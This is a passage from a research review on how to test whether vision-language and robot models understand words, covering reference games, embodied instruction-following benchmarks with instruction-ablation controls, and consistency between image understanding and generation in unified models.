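| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost 22 points ahead of GPT-5.5 when both read a person's description, but 3 points behind when both had to ask questions. It also asked more questions. Identifying a picture from a description and identifying it by asking questions are evidently different skills, and a test of the first would have put these two models in the wrong order for the second. GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 in the last column is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 by default reasons before it answers and GPT-5.4 does not.

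GPT-5.5 even did better on tangrams when it asked its own questions than when it read a human description of the figure. It trailed people by 41 points with only its questions and by 58 with the description. People tend to describe tangrams by what they look like, such as a dancer or an ice skater. In a follow-up, the guessers generally found more targets from descriptions that GPT-5.4 had written than from human ones, which also suggests that they had particular trouble with human descriptions.

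#### How many questions it takes

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so three questions distinguish at most 2³ = 8 pictures. A guesser needs four questions to be sure of the right picture in the tangram set (12 candidates), the dog set or the first basket set (13 each), and five in the second basket set (18).

Wang and Rambow allowed ten turns before the guesser had to choose, and a turn is one message. If the director's answers count towards the ten, the guesser has five questions. Identifying one basket can take four yes/no questions with 13 candidates and five with 18, so the guesser has one to spare in the smaller set and none in the larger. With 18 candidates, a single "unclear" leaves all 18 baskets, and a "no" to a question that fits only one basket leaves 17, while the four remaining questions can distinguish at most 16. The guesser could save some questions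 by crossing off baskets it had already chosen. It would then need 48 questions for all 12 targets in the larger set, or four each on average, but every early mistake would remove a later target.

The results fit this arithmetic fairly well. With questions only, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower than with a description on the first basket set and 33 points lower on the second. GPT-5.5 scored 9 and 30 points lower. The baskets also differ between the sets, so the number of candidates may not be the only reason for the larger drop on the second. It certainly isn't the only reason for the drop on tangrams, where Gemini lost 50 points with only 12 candidates. This is probably because few yes-or-no questions divide the abstract figures cleanly.

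#### Confidence and second thoughts

The guessers rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They were less confident when they had less information, but not by enough, and their confidence was usually higher than their accuracy. They were most overconfident in the vague-description and questions-only conditions, where the skill is mostly recognizing that one doesn't have enough information.

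The models could also revise earlier choices, as a person does on hearing a description that fits a basket already given to another target. They did so in two conditions, making 49 revisions across 8,576 selections. Of these, 26 replaced a wrong choice with the right one, 5 replaced the right choice with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong choice with another. About 3,500 choices in those conditions were still wrong at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 13 errors in 17 revisions. GPT-5.4 revised six choices without correcting any, and its confidence rose by 11 points on average.

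#### What limits the comparison with people

Wang and Rambow report that models fall well short of people, who found about 97% of the targets according to the published gaps. They kept only conversations in which the human pair had done well, which makes sense for collecting good descriptions but also raises the human score. No human pairs played with yes-or-no answers only. Human guessers might lose many points under that rule too, so the 37-point gap between them and GPT-5.5 in the questions-only condition doesn't measure how much better people are at asking questions.

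The simulated director is the other main limitation. If GPT-5.4 wrongly answers "no" to "Does it have handles?", even a perfect guesser is misled. Wang and Rambow repeated two conditions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as director. The guessers scored 1.1 points lower with a full description and 3.5 points lower with a vague one, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98). The choice of director therefore seems to affect the absolute scores more than the ranking. They did not repeat the questions-only condition, which depends most on the director.

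Seven of the eight models scored higher when they could ask questions about a full description than when they couldn't, but most of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The format may also have raised scores. On tangrams, GPT-5.4 Mini with high reasoning found 15.5% of targets from a description alone and 31.0% when it could ask questions. It asked almost none, so something other than the answers must have helped, perhaps having to write a message before choosing.

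### Settling on a name

Wang and Rambow mostly used first rounds. The human findings of 1986 were about what happens afterwards, when the same objects come back.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5 played with people or with a copy of itself. After every description, the partners learned whether the listener had picked the right tangram, and then swapped roles.

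| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The copies of GPT-5 started badly and ended almost perfect, so they learned from their earlier exchanges. But they hardly shortened their descriptions. Where people wrote "the ice skater", GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles. Only 5% of the descriptions between two copies were pure analogies, compared with 68% between two people.

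To see whether style was the obstacle, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, write very briefly and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its human partners took it for a person. Accuracy with human partners improved a little but stayed well below that of two people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual. Partners have to see enough of the same things in a figure to build on each other's descriptions.

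#### When models stop shortening, and when they get worse

Zeng, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell over the four rounds of their basket game when GPT-5.2 was the director, a role that stayed with the same player throughout. Two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92% and ended at 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85%, better than two people managed in the first round, and then fell by about 15 points a round. GPT-5.2 kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers accuracy just as much but is more a failure to keep track of the order than to understand words. Some human guessers asked for clarification at first and then seemed to give up.

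In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) later tried to reconcile these results with those for GPT-5. They ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, with two kinds of prompt. The implicit prompt asked for informative but concise messages and left the model to work out what this meant in the fifth round. The explicit prompt told the model to shorten its descriptions over the rounds.

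With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.5 averaged 710 words per round and barely shortened its descriptions. The explicit prompt cut the average by 76%. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used about three words per basket, such as "bunny red eye", all repeated from the previous round, and still matched 97.5% of the baskets. GPT-5.2 also became brief but less accurate. People shorten their descriptions without being told to, because long ones are tiring to type and read.

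The prompts differed in more than the instruction to be brief, for example in the format of the replies, so the instruction alone may not account for the whole effect. GPT-5.2's accuracy had declined steadily in the January study but was high with both prompts in this one. A likely reason is that the new set-up kept the pictures from earlier rounds in the model's input, whereas the old one kept only the text. Without the pictures, a model can still read "the tall one with loop handles" but cannot see which basket the phrase described, so it loses part of the common ground.

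Training can partly replace the instruction. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained language models on examples of people shortening their references. The models improved on text-only tasks unlike those they had trained on, but still formed conventions less well than people.

#### Reading someone else's shorthand

Conventions formed in a conversation are harder for outsiders to understand. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four open models transcripts of human tangram games and asked which of 12 figures a player meant. Without earlier turns, the models did little better than chance, while people who read the same messages did much better from the start. The models reached about 80% when the transcript contained the earlier rounds of the same game. With earlier rounds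 from other games, they reached only 30% to 50%, so general practice with tangrams was not enough. Accuracy also stayed low when the transcript left out the earlier descriptions of the target figure.

In a sense, the models are learning a pair's private vocabulary, but they may not be connecting it to the pictures, because the transcript also gave the letter of the right figure after each description. If "the dancer" was figure F in round two, a model can answer F when "dancer" comes up in round three without looking at any figure. Tan and colleagues tested this by removing the pictures. Accuracy in the first round dropped to about chance, as expected, but it rose in later rounds, and Llama 3.2 did better without the pictures in most conditions. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models showed almost no learning once the pictures changed places between turns. Any repeated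 game with fixed labels needs this kind of shuffling as a control, and it is easy to add.

#### Invented words

Some models can also make up a vocabulary. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had one model describe one of ten images so that another could find it. When limited to one word, GPT-4o often coined one, such as "Surfdog" for a COCO photograph. When allowed longer descriptions, it kept to ordinary English unless told otherwise.

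Carmeli and colleagues then instructed GPT-4o to devise a concise code for the images. On pictures of flags, messages of about ten characters led the receiver to the right image 89% of the time, against 79% for ordinary language of the same length. The code also beat ordinary language on photographs, but not on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. A receiver that treated the code as English did clearly worse. Like "scary rodent", these words work only for those who know the convention. But the sender made up its code before the game, and the receiver either got a copy or devised its own from the same images, so neither partner had to notice that the other was confused.

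### Crediting one partner with a pair's score

The studies above give some experimental support to Suglia and colleagues' view that interactive tasks matter most. GPT-5.2's first round as a director would have passed any single-turn test of description, and its trouble with a human partner showed only when the same baskets appeared again. Likewise, Gemini 3.1 Pro's excellent results with descriptions would not have predicted its score of 56.7% when it had to ask questions.

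The objection to games is that a good score has more possible causes than a good score on a matching test. In PhotoBook, a model can copy its partner's marks. In a repeated game with fixed labels, it can copy answers from the transcript. One partner can also make up for the other's weaknesses, as a patient person does by asking again in simpler words. A bad score, too, has more possible causes. GPT-5 found nearly every tangram when paired with a copy of itself but about 70% when paired with a person, so there is no single figure for how well GPT-5 plays. Accuracy varied even more when Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 8% to 63% per round, although they ran each of these pairings at most twice.

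Pairing a model with a copy of itself tells us the least about whether it understands word meanings. If the model called every dark blue shirt "teal", its copy would too, and they would always find each other's shirts. They would be using the word to get something done, the third of the four abilities, while applying it wrongly. A human partner would notice the mistake as soon as the model used "teal" to direct them to a navy shirt.

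Such games are the only tests so far that can show the fourth ability, adjusting to a partner, and the controls are simple. Suppose a person keeps calling the teal shirt "the greeny one". After a few rounds, the tester could move the photographs around, add a boy in a bright green shirt, and let the person ask for "the greeny one" again. A model that had only tied the phrase to a position on the page would choose the wrong photograph, and one that took the phrase literally would choose the green shirt. To find the teal one, a model has to use what this partner has meant by the phrase and recognise the shirt in its new place.

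## Following and giving instructions in an environment

A reference game ends when a player picks a picture. In a kitchen, after the instruction "slice the apple", the apple is either sliced or still whole, and a program can check which without a judge model or a human caption. This makes action a promising test of whether a model understands verbs, since a photograph shows only one moment of an event.

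Mistakes also have more serious consequences in an environment. After a bad caption, a model can still write a good one for the next picture. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that has to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator, but slices the only apple in the room and can then no longer complete the task.

The person giving the instruction can also make mistakes. Some of the workers who wrote ALFRED's instructions put "egg" when they meant "potato". Other workers checked for such errors, but nobody would check the instructions given to a household robot.

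### Routes, chores and a partner

Three designs make increasing demands on the agent.

| Design | What the agent receives | What it can do | Average length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | A written route | Move | About 6 actions | It stops near the destination |
| ALFRED | A written goal and written steps | Move, and handle or change objects | About 50 actions | The objects end up in the right state |
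| TEACh | Chat messages from a partner | The same, and ask questions | About 130 actions | The objects end up in the right state |

Room-to-Room (2018) uses photographs of real homes. The agent follows route instructions such as "walk past the bar and turn right", and nothing in the home changes as it moves.

For ALFRED, a planning program with full knowledge of the simulator produced 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks. Workers watched the videos and wrote a goal and step-by-step instructions for each. The agent sees only what is in front of it. It chooses one of 13 actions at a time, and to handle an object it must mark that object's pixels in its view. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the agent must meet four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a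 slice on the counter without heating it meets two of the four. People completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks.

In *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), a Commander knows the task and can look up where things are, but only a Follower, who does not know the task, can act. Human pairs exchanged about 14 messages per session on tasks from making coffee to preparing breakfast. About three quarters of them succeeded, and some failed because of dropped connections or trouble putting objects down. Boiling a potato was among the hardest tasks, partly because players had to work out that they could fill the pot from a cup.

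### Whether verbs need a body

Suglia and colleagues think that guessing games can teach an agent words for objects and their properties, but that words for actions and events call for an agent that acts in a three-dimensional world. They draw on the idea from psychology that knowing what a thing is includes knowing what one can do with it. They also draw on the idea that language is mainly about situations, and that understanding a situation means representing how its objects interact and what results. On this view, a caption for a picture of a sliced apple describes the result and leaves out most of what "slice" means.

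They also recommend that agents learn from videos of other people acting. This weakens the claim that an agent has to act itself, since a model might learn what slicing does by watching it.

The main objection to using these tasks as tests is that task success merges many abilities into one number, so a failure doesn't show which ability was missing (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *BEAR*). In ALFRED, for example, the hardest part is getting to the right object, according to work that Suglia and colleagues cite. Most of FILM, one of the leading systems on ALFRED in 2022, had nothing to do with language. It turned the goal sentence into a plan and left the rest to a map, a search procedure and fixed routines for handling objects.

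### Removing the instruction or the image

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained Room-to-Room agents with parts of the input missing. In one training method, the agent always moved along the correct route, whatever it predicted. In the other, it followed its own predictions and learned to get back on course. The table gives the percentage of routes completed in homes the agent had trained in and in new ones.

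| Agent received | Correct route, known homes | Correct route, new homes | Own choices, known homes | Own choices, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and images | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

With the first method, the agent without images did best in new homes. Even the agent with neither input beat a program that set off in a random direction (about 16%). It still had access to its last action and the possible moves, and the routes have regular shapes. With the second method, the full agent did best in both familiar and new homes, and the instruction added about 8 points in each. An agent that had learned nothing from the words could still complete 30.6% of the routes in familiar homes.

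This control reveals little about ALFRED because success was rare even with language. Shridhar and colleagues' best agent completed only 4.0% of the tasks in known rooms and 0.4% in new ones. Their agent without language completed 0.2%, so ALFRED appears to pass, but scores had little room to fall. A more informative test replays the demonstration up to one step and has the agent carry out only that step. The table gives scores in known rooms, adjusted for wasted moves.

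| Step | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 28 | 51 |
| Clean | 64 | 81 |
| Slice | 19 | 25 |
| Heat | 87 | 85 |

The agent heated objects as well without the instruction as with it, probably because the replay had left it near a microwave with something to heat. Its success is therefore not evidence that it understood "heat". For "go to", where the room has many possible destinations, the instruction nearly doubled the score.

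On TEACh, Padmakumar and colleagues gave a model the chat and actions from a recorded session and had it carry out the next part. In known rooms, a version without the chat succeeded 5.9% of the time, while the basic model with both chat and actions succeeded 4.8% of the time. The models with both were significantly better only in new rooms, by about one percentage point.

They also spent about 150 hours writing a Commander and a Follower by hand, and this pair completed 24.4% of the tasks. But the Commander's messages were action names with screen coordinates for the Follower to click, so the pair hardly needed language. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that a trained Follower had a success rate of nearly 0% when a simple Commander sent it the text of each next step.

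### Robot models without their instructions

The models above are old, and far more capable ones now control robot arms. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, where the best models succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) left the instruction blank. The scene usually makes the task clear in LIBERO's object suite, but it is compatible with several goals in the goal suite.

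| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, blank | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The object suite is a poor test of language for most of these models, though a fifth model, SmolVLA, never succeeded there without the instruction. The goal suite is a better test. Picking one of its ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time, and the models score close to that when the instruction is blank, so they evidently use the instruction to choose a task.

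A second control removes the instruction during training as well. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), this lowered one model's success on LIBERO by at most 6.0 points. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, against 47.8% when trained with instructions. These small losses are hard to reconcile with the collapse on the goal suite, unless the scenes contain faint cues that a model learns only when it has no text. Blanking the instruction only at test time measures how much a trained model depends on it, while training without it measures how much the benchmark requires it, which seems to be very little.

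### Rewording and replacing the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, reworded the instructions given to ten models. Success fell by 25.3 points on average, with losses ranging from 14.0 for one version of OpenVLA-OFT to 49.7 for the original OpenVLA. They call this a minor effect because most other changes, such as moving the camera, reduced success more.

A small drop in success when an instruction is reworded is ambiguous, because a model that understands the new wording and a model that ignores it should both still succeed. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a model given a string of random letters moved almost exactly as it did when told to put the salad dressing in the basket.

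Changing the goal separates the two explanations. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene. Success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. In *LangGap* (2026), which sets different tasks in the same scene, π0.5 succeeded 29.3% of the time with a new object and never with a new destination. A model might fail such tasks because it has never practised the movement, so the stronger evidence is that Fei and colleagues' models kept doing the old task.

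Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from the models' internal activity more than 99% of the time, but the models mostly did not act on this information.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that an instruction may work mainly as a label that selects one of the practised tasks. In its experiments, instructions about how to perform a task generally did not raise success, and frequent instructions during the task lowered it considerably. A person could therefore tell such a robot which task to start but could not reliably correct it with words.

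*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 responded strongly to directional language, though little to rephrasing or to the names of objects not in the scene. But the response to direction may depend on the scene. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements only when the model was given the matching image.

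### Where the failures arise

To find the source of failures, Qi and colleagues divided household tasks into 14 skills. To rinse a cup, for example, an agent has to work out the next step, find the tap, plan a path, locate the handle and predict how it turns. They tested 20 models on these skills with 4,469 questions about images and videos. GPT-5 scored highest, at 52%, while five volunteers averaged 89% on a smaller set.

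They then sorted GPT-4o's errors, judging 54.8% to be errors of perception and 22.4% errors of reasoning, with the rest mixed. In 35 longer episodes from a household simulator, perception and spatial reasoning accounted for 88% of the failures. Both models now have successors. The models answered questions but never moved anything, so the study cannot show how often a robot fails because of its grip.

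These percentages also separate perception from language too cleanly. In one error, a model mistook a poster for the journal named in the question. Qi and colleagues treat this as a perceptual error, but finding what "journal" applies to is also what a test of the word should measure.

### An agent that always brings the cup

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen hears "Bring me the cup" in 100 episodes and brings the cup every time. It may understand "cup". It may also have learned that the object to bring in this simulator's kitchens is a cup, and ignore the instruction. Or the word may trigger a practised movement to the shelf where the cup usually stands.

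| Change | Understands "cup" | Ignores the instruction | Uses "cup" as a label for a movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the instruction blank | Has no reason to bring the cup | Brings the cup | Has no movement to select |
| Ask for the bowl instead | Brings the bowl | Brings the cup | Brings the bowl, if it has practised this |
| Exchange the places of the cup and the bowl, then ask for the cup | Brings the cup | May bring either | Brings the bowl |
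| Take the cup away | Searches, then gives up | Reaches for the usual place | Reaches for the usual place |

*LIBERO-PRO* reports a real case like the one in the last row. A robot model still closed its gripper on the empty spot after its target had been removed.

Grant and colleagues found a related effect inside π0.5. They recorded its internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was doing another. On a real robot arm, they also moved the first task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the insertion, it went to the new position, so the model can use what it sees. The recorded activity apparently represented the object's position rather than the object itself.

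The best single test is to swap the two objects and ask for each in turn. An agent that ignores the instruction gets at most one right, and an agent that has learned to link each word to a place gets neither. The tester should first check that the agent can pick up the bowl, since a failure might otherwise be due to its grip.

Asking for different objects makes a success much stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose the probability that an agent understands is 0.5 beforehand, and that an agent with understanding succeeds 90% of the time. If the tester always asks for the cup, and an agent that ignores the words also brings it 90% of the time, a success leaves the probability at 0.5. If the tester instead asks for each of the five objects in the kitchen equally often, an agent that ignores the words can succeed at most 20% of the time, and one success raises the probability of understanding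 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

Verbs need the same kind of test. To test "heat", one could place the agent, holding a potato, between a microwave and a refrigerator, and ask it to heat the potato in some episodes and cool it in others.

### Abilities that task completion supports

Task completion bears most directly on the third of the four abilities, getting something done with words. The evidence is strong when the same scene allows several tasks and the agent does the one requested. The goal-suite results meet this condition for a small set of practised tasks. Without such variation, even a 96% success rate is hardly evidence, as OpenVLA-OFT's score with a blank instruction shows.

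These tasks give moderate evidence that an agent can apply words to things, but the strength of that evidence depends on the agent's input. *AgentSpec* (2026) still tests agents on seven ALFRED tasks, but gives them a list of nearby objects along with the images. An agent can then match "mug" in the instruction to "mug" in the list without recognising a mug in the images.

Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent draws inferences. An agent that fetches a knife when asked for a potato slice may have inferred that it needs the knife, or may have learned the sequence from demonstrations.

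Testing the fourth ability, adjusting to someone else's usage, requires a live partner. The two-agent version of TEACh provides one, as do setups in which a person corrects a robot as it works. Neither has yet produced good evidence of adjustment, because the two hand-written agents tested on TEACh shared a fixed code and the robots did not reliably benefit from correction.

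## The same model tested in more than one family

Unified multimodal models can both answer questions about images and generate images, so a tester can ask one model to find the teal shirt in a photograph and then to draw a teal shirt. A model that does well on the first task because it understands "teal" should also do well on the second, while one that relied on a shortcut probably wouldn't. However, people don't always pass this kind of test either.

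### Understanding and speaking in children

Children usually understand a word well before they say it. In Benedict's *Early lexical development* (2008, first published in 1979), eight infants understood 50 words at about 13 months and said 50 at about 18 months. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed the parents of 208 infants hearing two East African languages. Verbs made up about 15% of the first words these infants understood but less than 10% of the first words they said, so a count of spoken words would underestimate what they knew about verbs.

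Difficulty moving the mouth explains only part of the delay between understanding words and producing them, since adults also understand words they find hard to produce. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* examines whether the rest comes from the different computations that the two tasks require.

With grammar, children sometimes produce a form before they understand it. In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Dutch three-year-olds put subject and object in the right order in 92% of the sentences they produced, but picked the right picture for such a sentence only 70% of the time. For two-year-olds, the figures were 81% and 54%. *The Development of Temporal Concepts* also mentions that children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually don't understand them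 as adults do until they are six.

A difference in a model's performance on two tasks therefore doesn't show by itself that the model lacks understanding. But what children learn in one direction often carries over to the other without separate teaching. A five-year-old who is shown a new kind of animal called a blicket can immediately reply "I like blickets!"

### Answering in text and in pictures

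Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, built GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in text or by drawing. The questions test world knowledge, number, instruction following and reasoning. One world-knowledge question asks which animal researchers commonly use to study cancer because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the drawing version asks for an image of that animal. A number question shows three ducks and two birds and tells the model to swap the quantities. An instruction-following question asks for a kitchen scene without its fruit knife, and a reasoning question asks about the water level in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over one end. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, marks each answer right or wrong.

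On world knowledge, GPT-Image-1 got 95.9% of the text answers right, 68.0% of the images, and both for 66.7% of the questions. The third figure is a weak measure of consistency because the first two almost determine it. Only 4.1% of the text answers were wrong, so the share of questions with both answers right had to be between 63.9% and 68.0%.

A better comparison is with the score expected if success in the two formats were independent. For Bagel, an open unified model, the expected score is 0.882 × 0.585, or 51.6%, and the observed score was 52.2%. The table shows the same calculation for other rows.

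| Model and questions | Text right | Image right | Both right | Expected if unrelated | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, world knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% | 46.7–58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, world knowledge | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 57.1–62.6% |
| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 63.9–68.0% |
| EMU3.5, world knowledge | 60.1% | 58.3% | 47.7% | 35.1% | 18.5–58.3% |
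| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, instructions | 73.4% | 77.7% | 64.9% | 57.0% | 51.1–73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, reasoning | 61.3% | 30.5% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 0–30.5% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% | 29.1–56.1% |

Whether Bagel answers a world-knowledge question correctly in text barely predicts whether its drawing will be right. For EMU3.5, another open model, joint success is well above the rate expected if the two were independent. This could mean that it uses the same knowledge for both answers, but differences in question difficulty would produce the same result, since two entirely separate systems would both succeed with a mouse and both fail with an obscure plant. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could pair one model's text answers with another model's images. Only joint success above the rate for these mixed pairs would suggest shared knowledge.

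The GPT row may already combine two models. According to a caption to the GapEval examples, GPT-5-mini wrote the text answers and GPT-Image-1 drew the images, yet the results list GPT-Image-1 as a single unified model. Its text scores match neither the GPT-5-mini row nor the GPT-5 row. On number questions, for example, it scored 25.0%, while GPT-5-mini scored 30.3% and GPT-5 scored 24.1%. If the row does combine two models, its joint success on reasoning, ten points above the expected figure, can occur without shared knowledge.

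The judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 sample answers. An 8% error rate can't easily explain the 28-point gap between GPT-Image-1's text and image scores on world knowledge, unless the errors fall mostly on images. The error rate matters more for the number questions, where Bagel got both answers right only 2.4% of the time. Text and image answers also differ in how exact they have to be. The judge rejected "rats" as an answer to the cancer question because the reference was a mouse, but a drawing of a small rat might well pass for a mouse.

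### What the gap score measures

Wang, Chen and colleagues also give each model a gap score from 0 to 100, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model one ability for text and another for images, and gives each format a difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a point above it succeeds 73% of the time. If *d* is the size of the difference between a model's two abilities, the basic gap is

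*d* / (1 + *d*).

A correction then lowers the gap for questions the model got right in both formats and raises it for questions it got wrong in both. If *d* is 1.5, the basic gap is 60. With half the questions right in both formats and 10% wrong in both, the final gap is 40. With 2% right in both and 80% wrong in both, it is 88.

The correction makes the score hard to interpret, and the raw percentages are more informative. OneCAT, an open model, had a gap of 62 even though it got 9.0% of the number questions right in text and 9.8% in images. It was weak in both formats, but not inconsistent between them. The method also assigns a difficulty to each format but not to individual questions, so it can't show whether a model failed a question in both formats because the question was hard. Gap scores from a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a correlation of 0.97 with the first judge's, but this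 only shows that the score is repeatable.

### Teaching a fact in one direction

Wang, Chen and colleagues then tested directly whether the two abilities share knowledge. They taught the models about roughly 100 obscure landmarks, people and living things that the models previously could not name or draw. They also trained the models to swap the names of about 50 pairs of familiar objects, such as a boat and a car. Some training runs used only questions about pictures and others used only drawing, and the researchers tested both abilities afterwards.

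With swapped names, training on questions greatly improved the answers (0.62 for Bagel and 0.56 for OmniGen2) but hardly changed the drawings. For Show-o, training on drawing greatly improved the drawings (0.89) but hardly changed the answers. A model could therefore learn to call a boat a "car" and still draw an ordinary car when asked for one. Training carried over slightly better with new objects. Show-o's answers reached an accuracy of about 0.8 after a few thousand training steps, while its drawings took longer to come close to that level.

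This is better evidence of separation than the scores on the 646 questions, because the researchers controlled what the models learned and in which direction. Bagel's result is harder to interpret because training it on one ability alone destroyed the other, so the researchers mixed the new facts with its standard training data for both tasks. The measures also differed for the obscure objects, where a judge marked the text answers and CLIP compared the drawings with reference photographs. Brief training on a few dozen items may also teach only a narrow habit, and knowledge acquired over a model's whole training might be more widely shared.

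### Agreement on single facts

XTC-Bench, which Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, compares the two abilities fact by fact. A program breaks 2,000 photographs into about 31,000 facts, such as the colour of a car or the position of a person next to a bench. The model answers questions about the photograph, and it also draws a new picture from a description that contains the same facts. A judge model gives each fact a score *u* for the answer and a score *g* for the drawing, both between 0 and 1. The agreement on a fact is

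1 − |*g* − *u*|.

A fact that the model gets wrong both times counts as perfect agreement, so a second measure multiplies the agreement by the average of *g* and *u*. MMaDA, an open model, had the third-highest agreement of the nine models compared (0.630), but only because it was so often wrong in both directions, and its weighted score was 0.144. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an agreement of 0.706 and a weighted score of 0.623, and Bagel had 0.675 and 0.569.

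Gemini averaged 0.795 for drawing and 0.740 for answering. If the two abilities were unrelated and each result were simply right or wrong, the results would still agree by chance about 64% of the time, and partial credit can only raise this. The observed agreement of 0.706 is therefore not far above what two separate systems with the same averages would achieve.

Many of the disagreements also come from objects missing from the drawings. The photographs contain eight to ten objects on average, and a generator that leaves out the bench loses every fact about it. When an object appeared and the program could match it, all eight open models scored above 0.84 on its relations to other objects. Leaving out one object in ten therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't know what "next to" means.

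Wang, Zekas and colleagues also evaluated a GPT system, but they describe it as GPT-5 plus GPT-Image-1.5 and leave it out of the agreement results. GapEval would have been clearer if it had done the same with its GPT row.

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as consistent only if the model both answers correctly about a given image and draws the fact correctly from a caption. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.3% on answers, 88.1% on drawings and 86.9% on both. If success on the two tasks were independent, the expected joint score would be 86.6%. Bagel's joint score was 80.3%, compared with an expected 79.2%. As with GapEval's world-knowledge questions, when nearly all answers are correct, the joint score has to be close to the drawing score.

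This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. D-DiT, a model that uses diffusion for both text and images, had a higher joint score than TokenFlow (58.1% against 44.5%) despite weaker answers, and they suggest its unified design may be the reason. But D-DiT also drew more facts correctly (65.0% against 47.1%), which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Another part of *Unison* tests whether drawing helps a model to answer. For example, a model must work out the colour of a cube's top face from the flat pattern that folds into the cube, and it draws the cube before choosing among four options. Under the benchmark's rule, drawing helps if the combined score is above the average of the two separate scores. GPT-5.2 was 1.2 points above that average, Gemini 3 Pro was 0.5 points below it, and Bagel was 2.9 points below it. Drawing first therefore made little difference to the leading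 models and apparently hurt Bagel.

### Where the knowledge gets lost

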